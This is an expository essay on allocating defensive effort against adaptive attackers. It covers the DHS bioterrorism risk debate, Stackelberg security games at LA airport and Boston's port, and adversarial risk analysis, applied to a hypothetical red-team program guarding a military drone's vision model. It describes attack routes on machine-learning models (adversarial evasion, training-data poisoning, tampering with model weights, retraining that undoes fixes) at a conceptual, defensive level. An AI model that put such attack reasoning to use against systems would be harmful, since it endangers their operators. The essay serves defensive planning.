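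The reply is persuasive about the numbers on the day the analysts gave them. A good analyst who says 0.6 has presumably thought about why the opponent would choose evasion. But, as the council had objected, if the estimated deaths later change, that number stays the same until somebody asks the analysts again. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS said it planned to update the assessment every two years and promised to adopt whichever recommendations were credible, substantiated and actionable.

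DHS also pointed to a simpler analysis it had run alongside the event tree, which scored the agents on several criteria and confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the tree's priorities. This is some reassurance that the ranking didn't depend wholly on one technique. It is weak evidence about terrorists, because two methods can agree and both be wrong about what an attacker will do.

The department also disputed the council's account of its mathematics. It accepted that the formula for repeated attacks was wrong, but said the mistake would have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two, not ten. The published results were unaffected, it said, because it had divided each agent's risk by the total. It said it had explained this division to the committee, and that its White House customer found relative priorities useful. As the council had complained, however, the division hid any change in the total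 risk.

### Attackers who know less than the defender

DHS thought the council's alternative assumed terrorists could predict too much. In the council's decision tree, the attacker knows which choices early in a plot will eventually kill the most people. A biological attack has many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and the US government still couldn't always predict the result after a decade of building models. DHS doubted that a terrorist group would have comparable models.

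An attacker chooses the attack it expects to do the most damage, and its expectations may be wrong. Suppose the opponent in the three-route example wrongly believes that operators would notice an altered model file within hours. It values weight tampering at 2 instead of 10, so it prefers poisoning, which it correctly values at 6. If a program plans for the worst attack, it fixes weight tampering, and the opponent poisons the data and causes a loss of 6. A program that knew about the opponent's mistake would fix poisoning instead, and the opponent would switch to evasion, causing a loss of 4.

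DHS pointed out that nobody has good data on attackers' beliefs. Intelligence agencies already have trouble following what terrorists do, let alone how many deaths they expect. On this view, it is easier to ask analysts directly what an attacker will choose, since they have at least some record of past choices. This works better for roadside bombs than for attacks that have hardly ever happened. With few past choices to study, an analyst has to guess at the attacker's beliefs anyway, and readers can't see that guess in the single number the analyst gives.

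A defender with a fixed budget who prepares for the most damaging attack has less money to defend against smaller attacks that may be much more common. This objection to worst-case planning doesn't depend on the attacker making any particular mistake. In each period when the experts' original likelihoods are right and the attacker doesn't switch, fixing weight tampering instead of evasion adds 1.4 to the expected loss, and the benefit may never come.

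### Attack probabilities that follow attractiveness

Some versions of the TVC formula already let the probability of attack respond to the defences. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, start by estimating how good each attack looks to the attacker:

expected value to the attacker = *P* × *G* − (1 − *P*) × *L* − *C*.

Here *P* is the chance of success as the attacker sees it, *G* is the gain from success, *L* is the loss from failure and *C* is the cost of the attack. The analyst discounts this value if the attacker may not know that the route exists, and sets it to zero if the attack isn't worth making. Each attack's probability is its value divided by the total value of all the attacks. To get the number of attacks per year, the analyst multiplies these probabilities by a baseline rate, which comes from experts.

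McGill and his co-authors tried this on an invented chemical plant. Attackers could carry a bomb in on foot by three routes, drive a truck through the main gate, or use a manned or unmanned aircraft. The truck was the most attractive, with half of the total, because it did the most damage and the guards almost never stopped it. The plant's owner considered three improvements:

| Improvement | Cost per year | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
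|---|---|---|---|
| Better access control in an inner zone | $1,000 | $18,899 | $19,003 |
| Better detection at the perimeter, and signs | $2,500 | $18,899 | $19,248 |
| Vehicle barriers | $5,000 | $18,899 | $2,935 |

The first two raised the risk slightly because attackers shifted to other ways in. An analyst who kept the attack probabilities fixed would have missed this increase.

The same thing happens in the three-route example if the opponent values each attack by the damage it does and every attack succeeds unless its route has been fixed.

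| Route that the developers fix | Evasion | Poisoning | Weight tampering | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 7.6 |
| Evasion | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 8.5 |
| Poisoning | 0.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 8.3 |
| Weight tampering | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 5.2 |

Only the third fix helps. Closing a route that does less damage than the average attack moves the opponent toward routes that do more.

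McGill and colleagues say that their estimate is an upper bound on risk when the attacker wants the greatest loss and knows as much as the defender. The bound holds only if attackers choose options in proportion to their value. An attacker who always takes the best option would cause a loss of 10 here before any fix, well above the estimate of 7.6.

Another limit of their model is that the baseline rate stays constant. A defence can lead an attacker to move a bomb from one gate to another, but not to switch from bombs to computer intrusion. They accept that real attackers may make that switch. An analyst can also compare types of attack by attractiveness, but this gives only each type's share of the risk, not an annual total.

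In this framework, experts supply a baseline rate and some guesses about what attackers value and can see, and the model calculates the attack probabilities from these. Ezell and colleagues nonetheless cite it as a framework that takes attack probabilities as inputs. It comes close to what the National Research Council had asked for, and shows that an analyst can keep the TVC formula while letting the likelihoods change.

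### The letters of 2011

Ezell and Collins answered Brown and Cox in a one-page *Letter to the Editor* in the February 2011 issue of *Risk Analysis*. They thought the critics had overlooked the "obvious fact" that analysts consider what terrorists know when they judge how probable an attack is. Brown and Cox replied in the same issue that nobody can consider knowledge they don't have. They argued formally that if the attacker can tell apart situations that look identical to the analysts, the analysts' information may not determine the attacker's probabilities.

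Brown and Cox's formal point is correct, but it proves less than they want it to. In their two-plan example, analysts who knew what the attacker could find out were able to give sensible probabilities by averaging over the possible results, without seeing the actual ones.

Brown and Cox's argument is stronger when the analysts don't know that the attacker is doing any research. The analysts then have no list of possible results to average over, and may not notice that anything is missing from their estimate. So the disagreement is partly about how good the intelligence is. If the analysts know that an opponent has bought a copy of their vehicle detector, they can ask the experts what tests on the copy might reveal. Without that intelligence, they should trust their likelihoods less, but the experts can't tell them how much less.

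In their letters, Ezell and Collins and Brown and Cox also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Ezell and Collins objected that Brown and Cox had offered no proof that US intelligence analysts' judgement is worse than random guessing, and noted that many analysts risk their lives to collect the information. Brown and Cox replied that courage doesn't make an estimate accurate, and pointed to their example of an attacker who reads the ranking and avoids whatever ranks highest. The example shows that experts can do worse than chance against such an attacker, but not how often they do.

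Ezell and Collins also cited the accuracy targets of the DARPA crisis-forecasting project as a sign of high standards. Those targets don't show how accurate the forecasts were, and even a useless model could come close to meeting them. On the other side, Brown and Cox complained that nobody had ever shown the TVC framework to do better than random. It is fair to ask for that evidence, but it is hard to provide for bioterrorism because there have been too few attacks to score anybody's forecasts.

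### How well experts forecast

Brown and Cox relied on Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, but Tetlock's later work is more favorable to forecasters. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which teams gave numerical probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Brief training in probability, working in groups and pooling many people's forecasts all improved accuracy, and a small number of forecasters did well year after year. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes reported on about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, and their probabilities tended to be too cautious rather than too confident.

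These results make it hard to argue that experts as a group do no better than chance. They also suggest easy improvements for a test program, such as asking several experts separately, averaging their estimates and keeping a record of who was right.

It is less clear how much of this skill carries over to ranking attacks. Tournament questions had a deadline and an answer that everyone could check, but a program may never find out whether an opponent tried to poison its data, so its experts get little of the feedback that forecasters learn from. More importantly, tournament forecasts don't usually change the events they predict, whereas the red team's forecast decides which route the developers close, and an opponent may respond to that. A good tournament record is therefore stronger evidence that someone can judge an opponent's habits before the first fix than that they can judge what the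 opponent will do afterwards.

### Scoring again after each fix

Ezell and colleagues propose to account for adaptation by reassessing the probabilities whenever the defence changes. For example, von Winterfeldt and a colleague judged in 2006 that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from using them, so the probability of a missile attack should fall once the protection is in place. But it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest showing officials the revised risk beside the baseline.

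For the three-route example, an official would see that fixing evasion leaves an expected loss of 2.8 if the opponent doesn't react and 7.0 if it switches to the other routes in proportion. Showing both figures is more honest than showing either alone. But one is below the original expected loss of 5.2 and the other is above it, so the official still has to decide which to believe.

Re-scoring can be tested by comparing three programs over several rounds. Suppose that in each round the red team and developers permanently close one route, and the opponent then attacks once by the most damaging route still open. One program follows the original list. A second starts with the same list but re-scores the routes after each attack it observes. A third ignores likelihood and starts with the most damaging route.

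| Cycle | Original list | Scored again after each attack | Costliest route first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix evasion, lose 10 | Fix evasion, lose 10 | Fix weight tampering, lose 6 |
| 2 | Fix poisoning, lose 10 | Fix weight tampering, lose 6 | Fix poisoning, lose 4 |
| 3 | Fix weight tampering, lose 0 | Fix poisoning, lose 0 | Fix evasion, lose 0 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 10 |

Scoring again reduces the loss by 4, but the program learns nothing until it has suffered the worst possible attack. Once evasion is fixed, weight tampering ranks above poisoning only if the experts give tampering a likelihood above 0.375. If they treat the first attack as a fluke and raise their figure only from 0.1 to 0.3, the program will fix poisoning next and still lose 20.

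The original list does better against an opponent that doesn't adapt. If the likelihoods stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and attacks on closed routes fail, the expected losses over the three cycles are 2.8, 1.0 and 0, for a total of 3.8. Starting with the most damaging route gives expected losses of 4.2, 2.4 and 0, for a total of 6.6.

Re-scoring can fail even when the experts' new probabilities are exactly right, as it does against the opponent that switches in proportion. After the developers fix evasion, the experts correctly revise poisoning to 0.75 and weight tampering to 0.25. The scores are now 4.5 and 2.5, so the program fixes poisoning. The opponent then turns to weight tampering, which causes a certain loss of 10. The program's expected loss over the three cycles is 17, the same as if it had followed the original list.

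The experts said what the opponent would do only after each fix was made, but the program needed to know before choosing the fix. If it asks at the start what the opponent would do after each possible fix, the same experts will tell it that closing weight tampering first leaves an expected loss of about 4.7, the lowest of the three. Closing poisoning next leaves 4, for a total of about 8.7. Expert probabilities work well here if the program gets a separate set for each fix it is considering.

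### When retraining undoes a fix

The calculation assumes that a fix lasts, which is doubtful for a machine-learning model. Developers might fix evasion by training the vehicle detector on pictures of launchers under printed netting, then train it again some months later on desert video with no netting. The later training adjusts the same weights, and nothing in the desert video penalises the model for getting worse at netting, so it may lose the fix. Engineers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The developers can reduce the risk by keeping the netting pictures in every later training set, but they still need to test the new version.

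Retraining can reopen the other two routes as well. Developers who removed the marked frigates from their satellite pictures may buy another batch from the same supplier that contains new ones. To guard against weight tampering, they may have recorded a digital fingerprint of the approved model file, so that the aircraft's computer rejects any file that doesn't match. A retrained model needs a new fingerprint, and if an intruder alters the file before the developers record it, the computer will accept the altered version. Restricting who can log in to the maintenance computer is a more lasting fix because it doesn't depend on the file's contents.

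If retraining reopened weight tampering just before the third attack, the program that started with the most damaging route would lose 20 instead of 10. A program that rescores its routes should therefore keep repaired routes on the list and rerun the old attacks against every new version of the model before lowering those routes' scores.

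## The case for planning against the attacker's best reply

Experts who give a separate set of likelihoods for every possible fix are predicting how the opponent would respond. Game theorists prefer to calculate the response by estimating what each attack is worth to the opponent and assuming the opponent will pick the best one available. They then look for the defence that minimises the harm from that choice. Police at Los Angeles airport began planning patrols this way in 2007, and the US Coast Guard followed in 2011.

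### The rules of the game

The usual model is a Stackelberg security game, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rival responds. The defender commits to a plan, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines the game as follows.

The defender has several targets and too few guards, dogs or boats to cover them all. The plan gives each target *i* a coverage *c*ᵢ, which is the probability that the defender is protecting it when the attack comes. Each side has two payoffs for each target, one for an attack that meets a defender and one for an attack that doesn't. If the attacker chooses target *i*, the defender's expected payoff is

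*c*ᵢ × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*ᵢ) × (payoff if uncovered).

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form, with the attacker's own two numbers. Covering the target that is attacked always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Covering other targets does not affect either payoff.

The attacker's best response is to attack the target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker, given the defender's coverage. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker best responds to whatever plan it sees, and the defender chooses the plan that gives the defender the best result given those responses. If several targets tie, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. This assumption is reasonable because the defender can usually break a tie by moving a small amount of coverage. Without it, there might be no best plan, only a series of plans that keep improving by smaller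 and smaller amounts.

Announcing a plan to an enemy can benefit the planner. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the leader chooses *a* or *b* and the follower chooses *c* or *d*. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets one more from *a* than from *b*, whatever the follower does. If both move at once, the leader plays *a*, the follower plays *c*, and each gets 1. But suppose the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between *a* and *b*. The follower expects 0.5 from either reply and breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing *d*, so the leader averages 2.5. This result requires the follower to know the odds but not see how the coin lands. If the follower saw the coin first, it would play *c* against *a* and *d* against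 *b*, and the leader would average only 1.5.

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to find the best plan efficiently when the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. The planner first assumes that the attacker will choose target 1 and finds the coverage that gives the defender the highest payoff from an attack there. The coverage must stay within the defender's resources, and no other target may be worth more to the attacker than target 1. The payoffs and limits involve only fixed numbers multiplied by coverages and added up, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The planner repeats this for every other target and keeps the plan with the best result for the defender. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* shows how to merge the separate programs into one.

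### The three-route example as a game

In the three-route example, the routes are the targets, and a route's coverage is its share of the test effort, which is also the chance that the developers fix its flaw. Suppose that the opponent gains exactly what the defender loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. The opponent compares three expected losses,

evasion: 4 × (1 − *e*)

poisoning: 6 × (1 − *p*)

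weight tampering: 10 × (1 − *w*),

and takes the route with the largest. If one route stands above the other two, the defender can lower the worst loss by moving some effort to it. The best plan therefore makes all three equal. If *V* is their common value, then *e* = 1 − *V*/4, *p* = 1 − *V*/6 and *w* = 1 − *V*/10. The shares add up to 1, so

3 − *V* × (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/10) = 1, which gives *V* = 3.87.

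The minimax allocation divides effort so that the worst loss an attacker can cause is as small as possible. It assigns about 3 percent of the effort to evasion, 35 percent to poisoning and 61 percent to weight tampering.

| Plan | Expected loss if the experts' likelihoods hold | Expected loss if the opponent makes its best response to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| All effort on evasion | 2.8 | 10 |
| Effort in proportion to the static scores | 3.3 | 8.1 |
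| All effort on weight tampering | 4.2 | 6 |
| Minimax allocation | 3.87 | 3.87 |

The minimax plan has the same figure in both columns because the defender loses 3.87 on average whichever route the opponent chooses. If the experts are right and the opponent ignores the plan, the program loses 1.07 more than it would have by testing only evasion. In exchange, it avoids the possible loss of 10.

A planner who uses this method no longer needs to know how likely each attack is, but does need to know how effective testing is. Suppose that putting all the effort into one route would fix its flaw only half the time. Weight tampering would then cause an average loss of 5 even if it got all the effort. Evasion can never cause that much loss, so it gets no effort. Weight tampering gets 87.5 percent and poisoning gets 12.5 percent, which makes the worst average loss 5.63. If full effort worked less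 than 40 percent of the time, all of it should go to weight tampering.

### Why the attack probabilities rank nothing

The same game gives attack probabilities if the two sides choose at the same time, so that the opponent can't see the defender's plan. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The defender still divides its effort 3, 35 and 61. The opponent has to choose its route at random, because a defender who could predict the route would move all its effort there.

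In equilibrium, the attacker must be less likely to choose a route the greater the loss it would cause. Extra effort on a route saves the defender an amount proportional to the probability of attack there times the loss. If this product were larger for poisoning than for the other routes, the defender would gain by moving effort to poisoning, so the products must be equal.

| Route | Loss | Share of effort | Probability of attack | Probability × loss |
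|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 4 | 3% | 48% | 1.94 |
| Poisoning | 6 | 35% | 32% | 1.94 |
| Weight tampering | 10 | 61% | 19% | 1.94 |

Even if an analyst got these probabilities exactly right, multiplying them by the losses would produce three equal scores. Those scores would give the red team no reason to test one route before another, although the best plan puts nineteen times as much effort into weight tampering as into evasion. The National Research Council wanted attack probabilities to be an output of the analysis, as they are here, but the planner doesn't need them.

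Weight tampering is the most damaging attack and also the rarest. Because so much of the defence is devoted to it, it is worth no more to the opponent than evasion, and if the opponent used it more often, the defender would gain by guarding against it even more heavily. A defender who reviewed past records might see few attempts at weight tampering and conclude that the effort spent there was wasted. If the defender moved half of that effort to evasion, the opponent could cause an expected loss of 6.94 by tampering with the weights.

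This argument does not require the attacker to gain exactly what the defender loses. Korzhyk and colleagues show that when the defender can cover any target, and barring ties at the margin, the equilibrium probability of attack on each partly covered target is inversely proportional to how much covering it would reduce the defender's loss from an attack. Real opponents may not play the equilibrium, though, and the defender may then learn something from their habits.

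### An opponent with other aims

An opponent may also want something other than damage. A commander who is losing missile launchers to drones might care far more about evasion than anything else. Suppose this opponent values successful evasion at 10, poisoning at 6 and weight tampering at 4, while the defender's losses from the same three attacks stay at 4, 6 and 10. A planner who knows these values can solve one linear program for each route.

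All three programs give the same division of effort: 61 percent to evasion, 35 percent to poisoning and 3 percent to weight tampering. This leaves the opponent indifferent among the routes, but the defender's expected loss is 1.55 from evasion, 3.87 from poisoning and 9.68 from weight tampering. Under the tie-breaking rule, the opponent picks evasion, so the planner forecasts a loss of 1.55.

Relying on that forecast would be rash, because if the opponent values weight tampering slightly more than the planner thought, it will choose that route and the loss will be 9.68. A robust plan allows for such errors. Suppose the analysts are confident only that the opponent values evasion at 8 or more, poisoning at 7 or less and weight tampering at 5 or less. Putting 46.6 percent of the effort into evasion, 38.9 percent into poisoning and 14.5 percent into weight tampering keeps evasion at least as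 attractive as the other routes throughout those ranges. The expected loss rises to 2.14, but it no longer depends on exact estimates of the three values.

A program can build the minimax plan from its own losses without knowing the opponent's values, and will then lose 3.87 whichever route the opponent prefers. The National Research Council similarly pointed out that if a defender plans to minimise deaths and the terrorists turn out to want something else, the defender does better than planned. A defender who plans around a guess about what the opponent wants has no such assurance.

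### Adding the defender's response

The council's review also described a game with a third move, in which the defender responds to the attack. Gerald Brown, one of the critics of fixed likelihoods, developed it with two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School. They had already built more than a hundred prototype models of this kind for infrastructure protection and similar problems.

In the first stage the defender chooses a set of investments, *d*. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack, *a*. The defender then limits the damage with a response, *m*, using only what the earlier investments have put in place. The defender looks for the *d* that makes

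the maximum over *a* of [damage from *a* given *d* − the most that any available *m* can save]

as small as possible. In the council's illustration, the government could buy 100 million doses of one anthrax vaccine or of another. After an anthrax attack it can hand out vaccine, but only if it has already bought some.

For a military AI program, the third stage might mean restoring a clean copy of the model. Suppose a squadron securely stores a copy of the approved file, and restoring it quickly cuts the loss from weight tampering from 10 to 3. The copy came from the same training data as the model in use, so restoring it doesn't reduce the loss from data poisoning. If the program has done no testing, an opponent who knows about the copy will poison the data and cause a loss of 6, while one who doesn't know will tamper with the weights and cause a loss of only 3.

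The council thought that investments on the scale of national biodefence were too large to hide, but that the government might be able to hide how well it could respond. Such secrecy is useful mainly when knowing about the response would change which attack looks most damaging, as it does for the squadron.

The council argued that good management means preparing for the worst attack, as in this model. In its illustration, the government knows which vaccines it could buy and which diseases they prevent. But a red team often doesn't know which flaws exist until it has looked.

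### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and when to send bomb-sniffing dogs to each of the eight terminals. Before that, they had run one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated among the roads in a fixed order. Anyone who kept notes for a few weeks could have worked out where the next checkpoint would be.

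Security experts supply the payoffs. ARMOR solves a Stackelberg game with several types of attacker, then draws each day's schedule at random from the resulting probabilities. Dogs visit the most important terminals more often, but an attacker who has watched for months still can't tell where they will be tomorrow. The police can override the schedule, but in practice they haven't.

ARMOR's developers reviewed the evidence for it in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). By their calculation, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the airport better than six teams assigned at random with equal odds for every terminal. But the calculation assumes ARMOR's own payoffs and an attacker who responds optimally to the schedule, and ARMOR is designed to produce the best schedule under those same assumptions. The result therefore shows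 how much the police gain if those assumptions are right, but it doesn't test them.

The developers also checked what would happen if the defender's losses from successful attacks were four times as large. The plans for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the plan for two changed slightly. This is a weak test, because Korzhyk and colleagues' results imply that with a single type of attacker and freedom to cover any target, the best plan normally depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Getting those payoffs wrong could matter much more, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

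They then tested the schedules on volunteers, who played a game called "pirates and treasure" in which they chose which treasure to go after and earned money according to how well they did. Some were told exactly how often the pirates guarded each treasure, and others were not. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal odds in every version, often by a large margin. This is better evidence than the calculation because the volunteers could choose badly or in unexpected ways, although they may not have much in common with terrorists.

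Results at the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms and led to five arrests, and one of those stops produced 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009) also mention police reports of more arrests for drugs and concealed weapons since ARMOR began. But the airport had raised its security budget and was running several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would have produced more arrests under any schedule. In addition, someone with a gun in the car isn't necessarily planning an attack.

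Taylor and colleagues thought these finds suggested that the checkpoints were catching potential attackers at a high rate. They couldn't know the rate, because nobody counts the weapons that get through. The police also kept confidential the arrest statistics needed for a comparison with other security measures. Switching ARMOR on and off on different days would have tested its effect, but the developers considered this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They couldn't measure deterrence either, because there is no record of attacks that people decided against.

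### An opponent who cannot watch

The people running a test program might reasonably doubt that a game with an observant attacker describes their situation. An attacker can watch an airport road from a parked car, but it's much harder to watch a red team at work on a closed network.

In many games, the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan if the attacker strikes only one target and the defender can always choose to cover fewer targets than its resources allow. The airport and port patrols meet these conditions. The three-route example does too, because the program can divide its effort in any way.

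Air marshals don't meet the condition because a marshal who protects an outbound flight has to protect the return flight as well. Even so, in Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments with games of this sort, the Stackelberg plan was almost always also a Nash plan. Red-team work has similar constraints. A team that gets permission to attack a supplier's network may have to test the data and the model files on the same visit.

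The match breaks down more often if the attacker can hit several targets at once. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender can guard one of three targets and the attacker can hit two. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. For each of the other two, the losses are 3 and 0. If the attacker observes the defender's strategy before attacking, the defender should guard the first target two-thirds of the time to deter an attack on it. If the attacker can't observe the strategy, guarding the first target can't deter an attack and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender should never guard it. An opponent who can poison the data and tamper with the weights in the same campaign might present this problem.

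In the Nash version, the attacker can't see the plan, so it has to work out what the defender would do, which requires knowing what the defender values. Korzhyk and colleagues admit that this is harder to justify in practice than assuming an attacker who sees the plan and only has to compare its own options. In the zero-sum version of the three-route example, the attacker's mistakes don't harm the defender, because the minimax plan holds the expected loss to 3.87 whichever route the attacker chooses.

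### Boston's patrol boats and attackers who make mistakes

Coast Guard boats can't be at every ferry terminal and fuel dock in the port of Boston all day. Since April 2011, the Coast Guard has planned patrols there with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), which Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) describe in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York began using it in early 2012, and Los Angeles and Long Beach began later.

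PROTECT differs from ARMOR in expecting the attacker to make mistakes. It uses a formula called quantal response, in which better targets are more likely choices but not certain ones:

probability of attacking target *i* = exp(*λ* × *G*ᵢ) / sum over all targets *j* of exp(*λ* × *G*ⱼ).

*G*ᵢ is what the attacker can expect to gain from target *i*, and *λ* measures how carefully the attacker chooses. If *λ* is 0, the attacker is equally likely to pick any target. As *λ* grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best one. With *λ* = 1.5, the value PROTECT uses, the attacker is about 4.5 times as likely to pick a given target as one worth a point less. The attacker's payoffs in the Boston game ran from −5 to 10, so one point is a fairly small difference.

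The evidence for quantal response comes from experiments with people. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared it with prospect theory, which accounts for how people misjudge small probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Shieh and colleagues report that quantal response described the volunteers' choices better than competing models did. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, offer a robust method as an alternative to relying on better models of how people decide.

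Nobody had data to estimate *λ* for terrorists in Boston. Coast Guard experts ruled out an attacker who chooses blindly and one who never makes a mistake, and settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. At 0.5, a one-point advantage makes a target only 1.6 times as likely to be chosen, and at 4 it makes it 55 times as likely. The developers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across the range. The calculation therefore still depends on expert judgement, but the experts estimate one number about how well the attacker chooses instead of a likelihood for every target.

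In simulations of the Boston game, the plan built for *λ* = 1.5 did better across the experts' whole range than a plan built for a perfectly rational attacker. Its advantage grew when crews missed some of their patrols. A plan for a perfectly rational attacker makes many targets equally attractive, so a missed patrol can leave one of them weaker than the rest, and a careful attacker will choose it. PROTECT's plan usually has a single worst target and loses less when crews miss a few patrols. However, the simulated attackers all followed the quantal response formula, which favours a plan designed around it.

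In the three-route example, allowing for the opponent's mistakes changes little. If the opponent values each attack by its expected damage, the best plan lowers the expected loss from 3.87 to about 3.85 when *λ* is 1.5, and to about 3.82 when *λ* is 0.5. The static ranking still does badly. Even when *λ* is 0.5, an opponent who faces a program that has tested only evasion will tamper with the weights 88 percent of the time, and the expected loss is about 9.5. Missed work is a more serious concern. If the team loses access to the model files and ten points of the effort planned for weight tampering goes undone, the worst loss under the minimax plan rises from 3.87 to 4.87.

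The Coast Guard compared patrols in Boston before and after PROTECT. Before, crews went out much less on one day of the week, and on some days they visited less valuable areas more often than valuable ones. Afterwards, the weekly drop in patrols disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently got more visits. This is good evidence that PROTECT changed the patrols in the intended way.

It is unclear whether PROTECT made the port safer. A team of mock attackers, who took the point of view of people with ties to al-Qaeda, judged that the patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT than before, but Shieh and colleagues give no figures for the improvement. Crews reported no illicit activity before PROTECT and some afterwards, and port businesses remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. But the mock attackers had also given the crews new guidance on how to patrol, so the developers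 credit both.

Users sometimes distrusted the random schedules. One noticed that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. and asked whether the program was broken. With 60 patrols spread at random over 24 starting hours, about two hours would go unused by chance. A test manager who uses a minimax plan should expect similar questions, such as why the attack that everyone considers most likely gets 3 percent of the effort.

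### How testing differs from patrolling

A Coast Guard patrol protects a ferry terminal only while the boat is there, and the Coast Guard has to choose where to patrol again the next day. When a red team finds a flaw, the developers can try to fix it permanently, unless retraining or some other change brings it back. This difference affects what the opponent can learn and what the defender should do next.

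Random patrols work because even an attacker who knows the odds can't know where the boat will be at the moment of attack. The coin toss in the small game is secret in the same way. A finished fix, however, stays in place while the opponent probes the system. If the opponent can find out which routes are still open, it can cause more than the average loss of 3.87. Under the minimax plan, there's a 39 percent chance that the route through the model files is still open, in which case the opponent will use it and cause a loss of 10. If the fixes succeed or fail independently, the expected loss is about 7.1.

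Against this better-informed opponent, the program should put all its effort into weight tampering and accept a loss of 6 from poisoning. When all three routes are open, splitting the effort makes sense only while the opponent is unsure of the results. A program that uses the minimax plan therefore has reason to guard its list of fixes at least as carefully as its test schedule. Fixes for weight tampering are easier to keep secret than fixes for evasion, because an opponent can try out evasion on a captured drone.

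Permanent fixes also shrink the problem from one round to the next, whereas a police force with the same dogs and terminals faces the same problem every morning. If the red team's first round of work fixes weight tampering, only evasion and poisoning remain. If the opponent can't see the results of the next round, the next unit of effort should go 40 percent to evasion and 60 percent to poisoning, for a worst expected loss of 2.4. If the opponent can see them, and the fixes again succeed or fail independently, the split should be 25 percent to evasion and 75 percent to poisoning, for an expected loss of 3.75.

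## The case for forecasting the attacker's decision

The minimax plan gives 61 percent of the test effort to weight tampering because an opponent might use it. If most opponents cannot reach the model files, much of that effort guards against attacks that hardly anyone can make. Forecasters want to use what the analysts know about opponents' access. They derive attack probabilities by estimating what the opponent wants, believes and can do, and working out which attack such an opponent would choose against each possible defence.

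The method is called adversarial risk analysis (ARA). Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), mainly with auctions in mind, and two of them later applied it to terrorism. It is Bayesian, so the defender uses probabilities to describe everything it doesn't know about the opponent.

### Neither Nature nor Mr. Spock

*Adversarial Risk Analysis*, an article in the magazine *Chance* with the same title as the 2009 paper, calls both classical risk analysis and classical game theory obviously wrong for counterterrorism. It compares the opponent in risk analysis to Nature, which has no aims, and the opponent in game theory to Mr. Spock, who can calculate almost without limit.

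In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua offer adversarial risk analysis (ARA) as an alternative to the event trees that Ezell and colleagues defend, but spend more time on game theory. They object mainly to its assumption of common knowledge, which is that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that the other knows its own. A Stackelberg game assumes less, but the defender still has to know what the attacker values, which terrorists and foreign armies try to hide.

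John Harsanyi's 1967 answer was that each player belongs to one of several types and knows only its own. For example, one type of opponent might be able to reach the model files while another can't. But in his solution both sides start from the same probabilities for the types, and each knows that the other does. Rios and Rios Insua object that this would require enemies to tell each other their private beliefs. ARA needs only the defender's probabilities, which the opponent doesn't have to agree with or know about.

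Rios and Rios Insua also reject attack probabilities that are proportional to how attractive each attack looks. They are criticizing a proposal by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, but the criticism applies equally to McGill and colleagues' model. An opponent that values weight tampering at 10 and data poisoning at 6 will tamper with the weights every time, though a proportional rule would give poisoning a probability of three in eight. In ARA, the opponent's choice is uncertain because the defender doesn't know these values.

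### From the opponent's problem to an attack probability

The defender begins by writing down its own problem. For each defence *d* it might choose,

expected loss from *d* = sum over all attacks *a* of *p*(*a* | *d*) × *L*(*d*, *a*).

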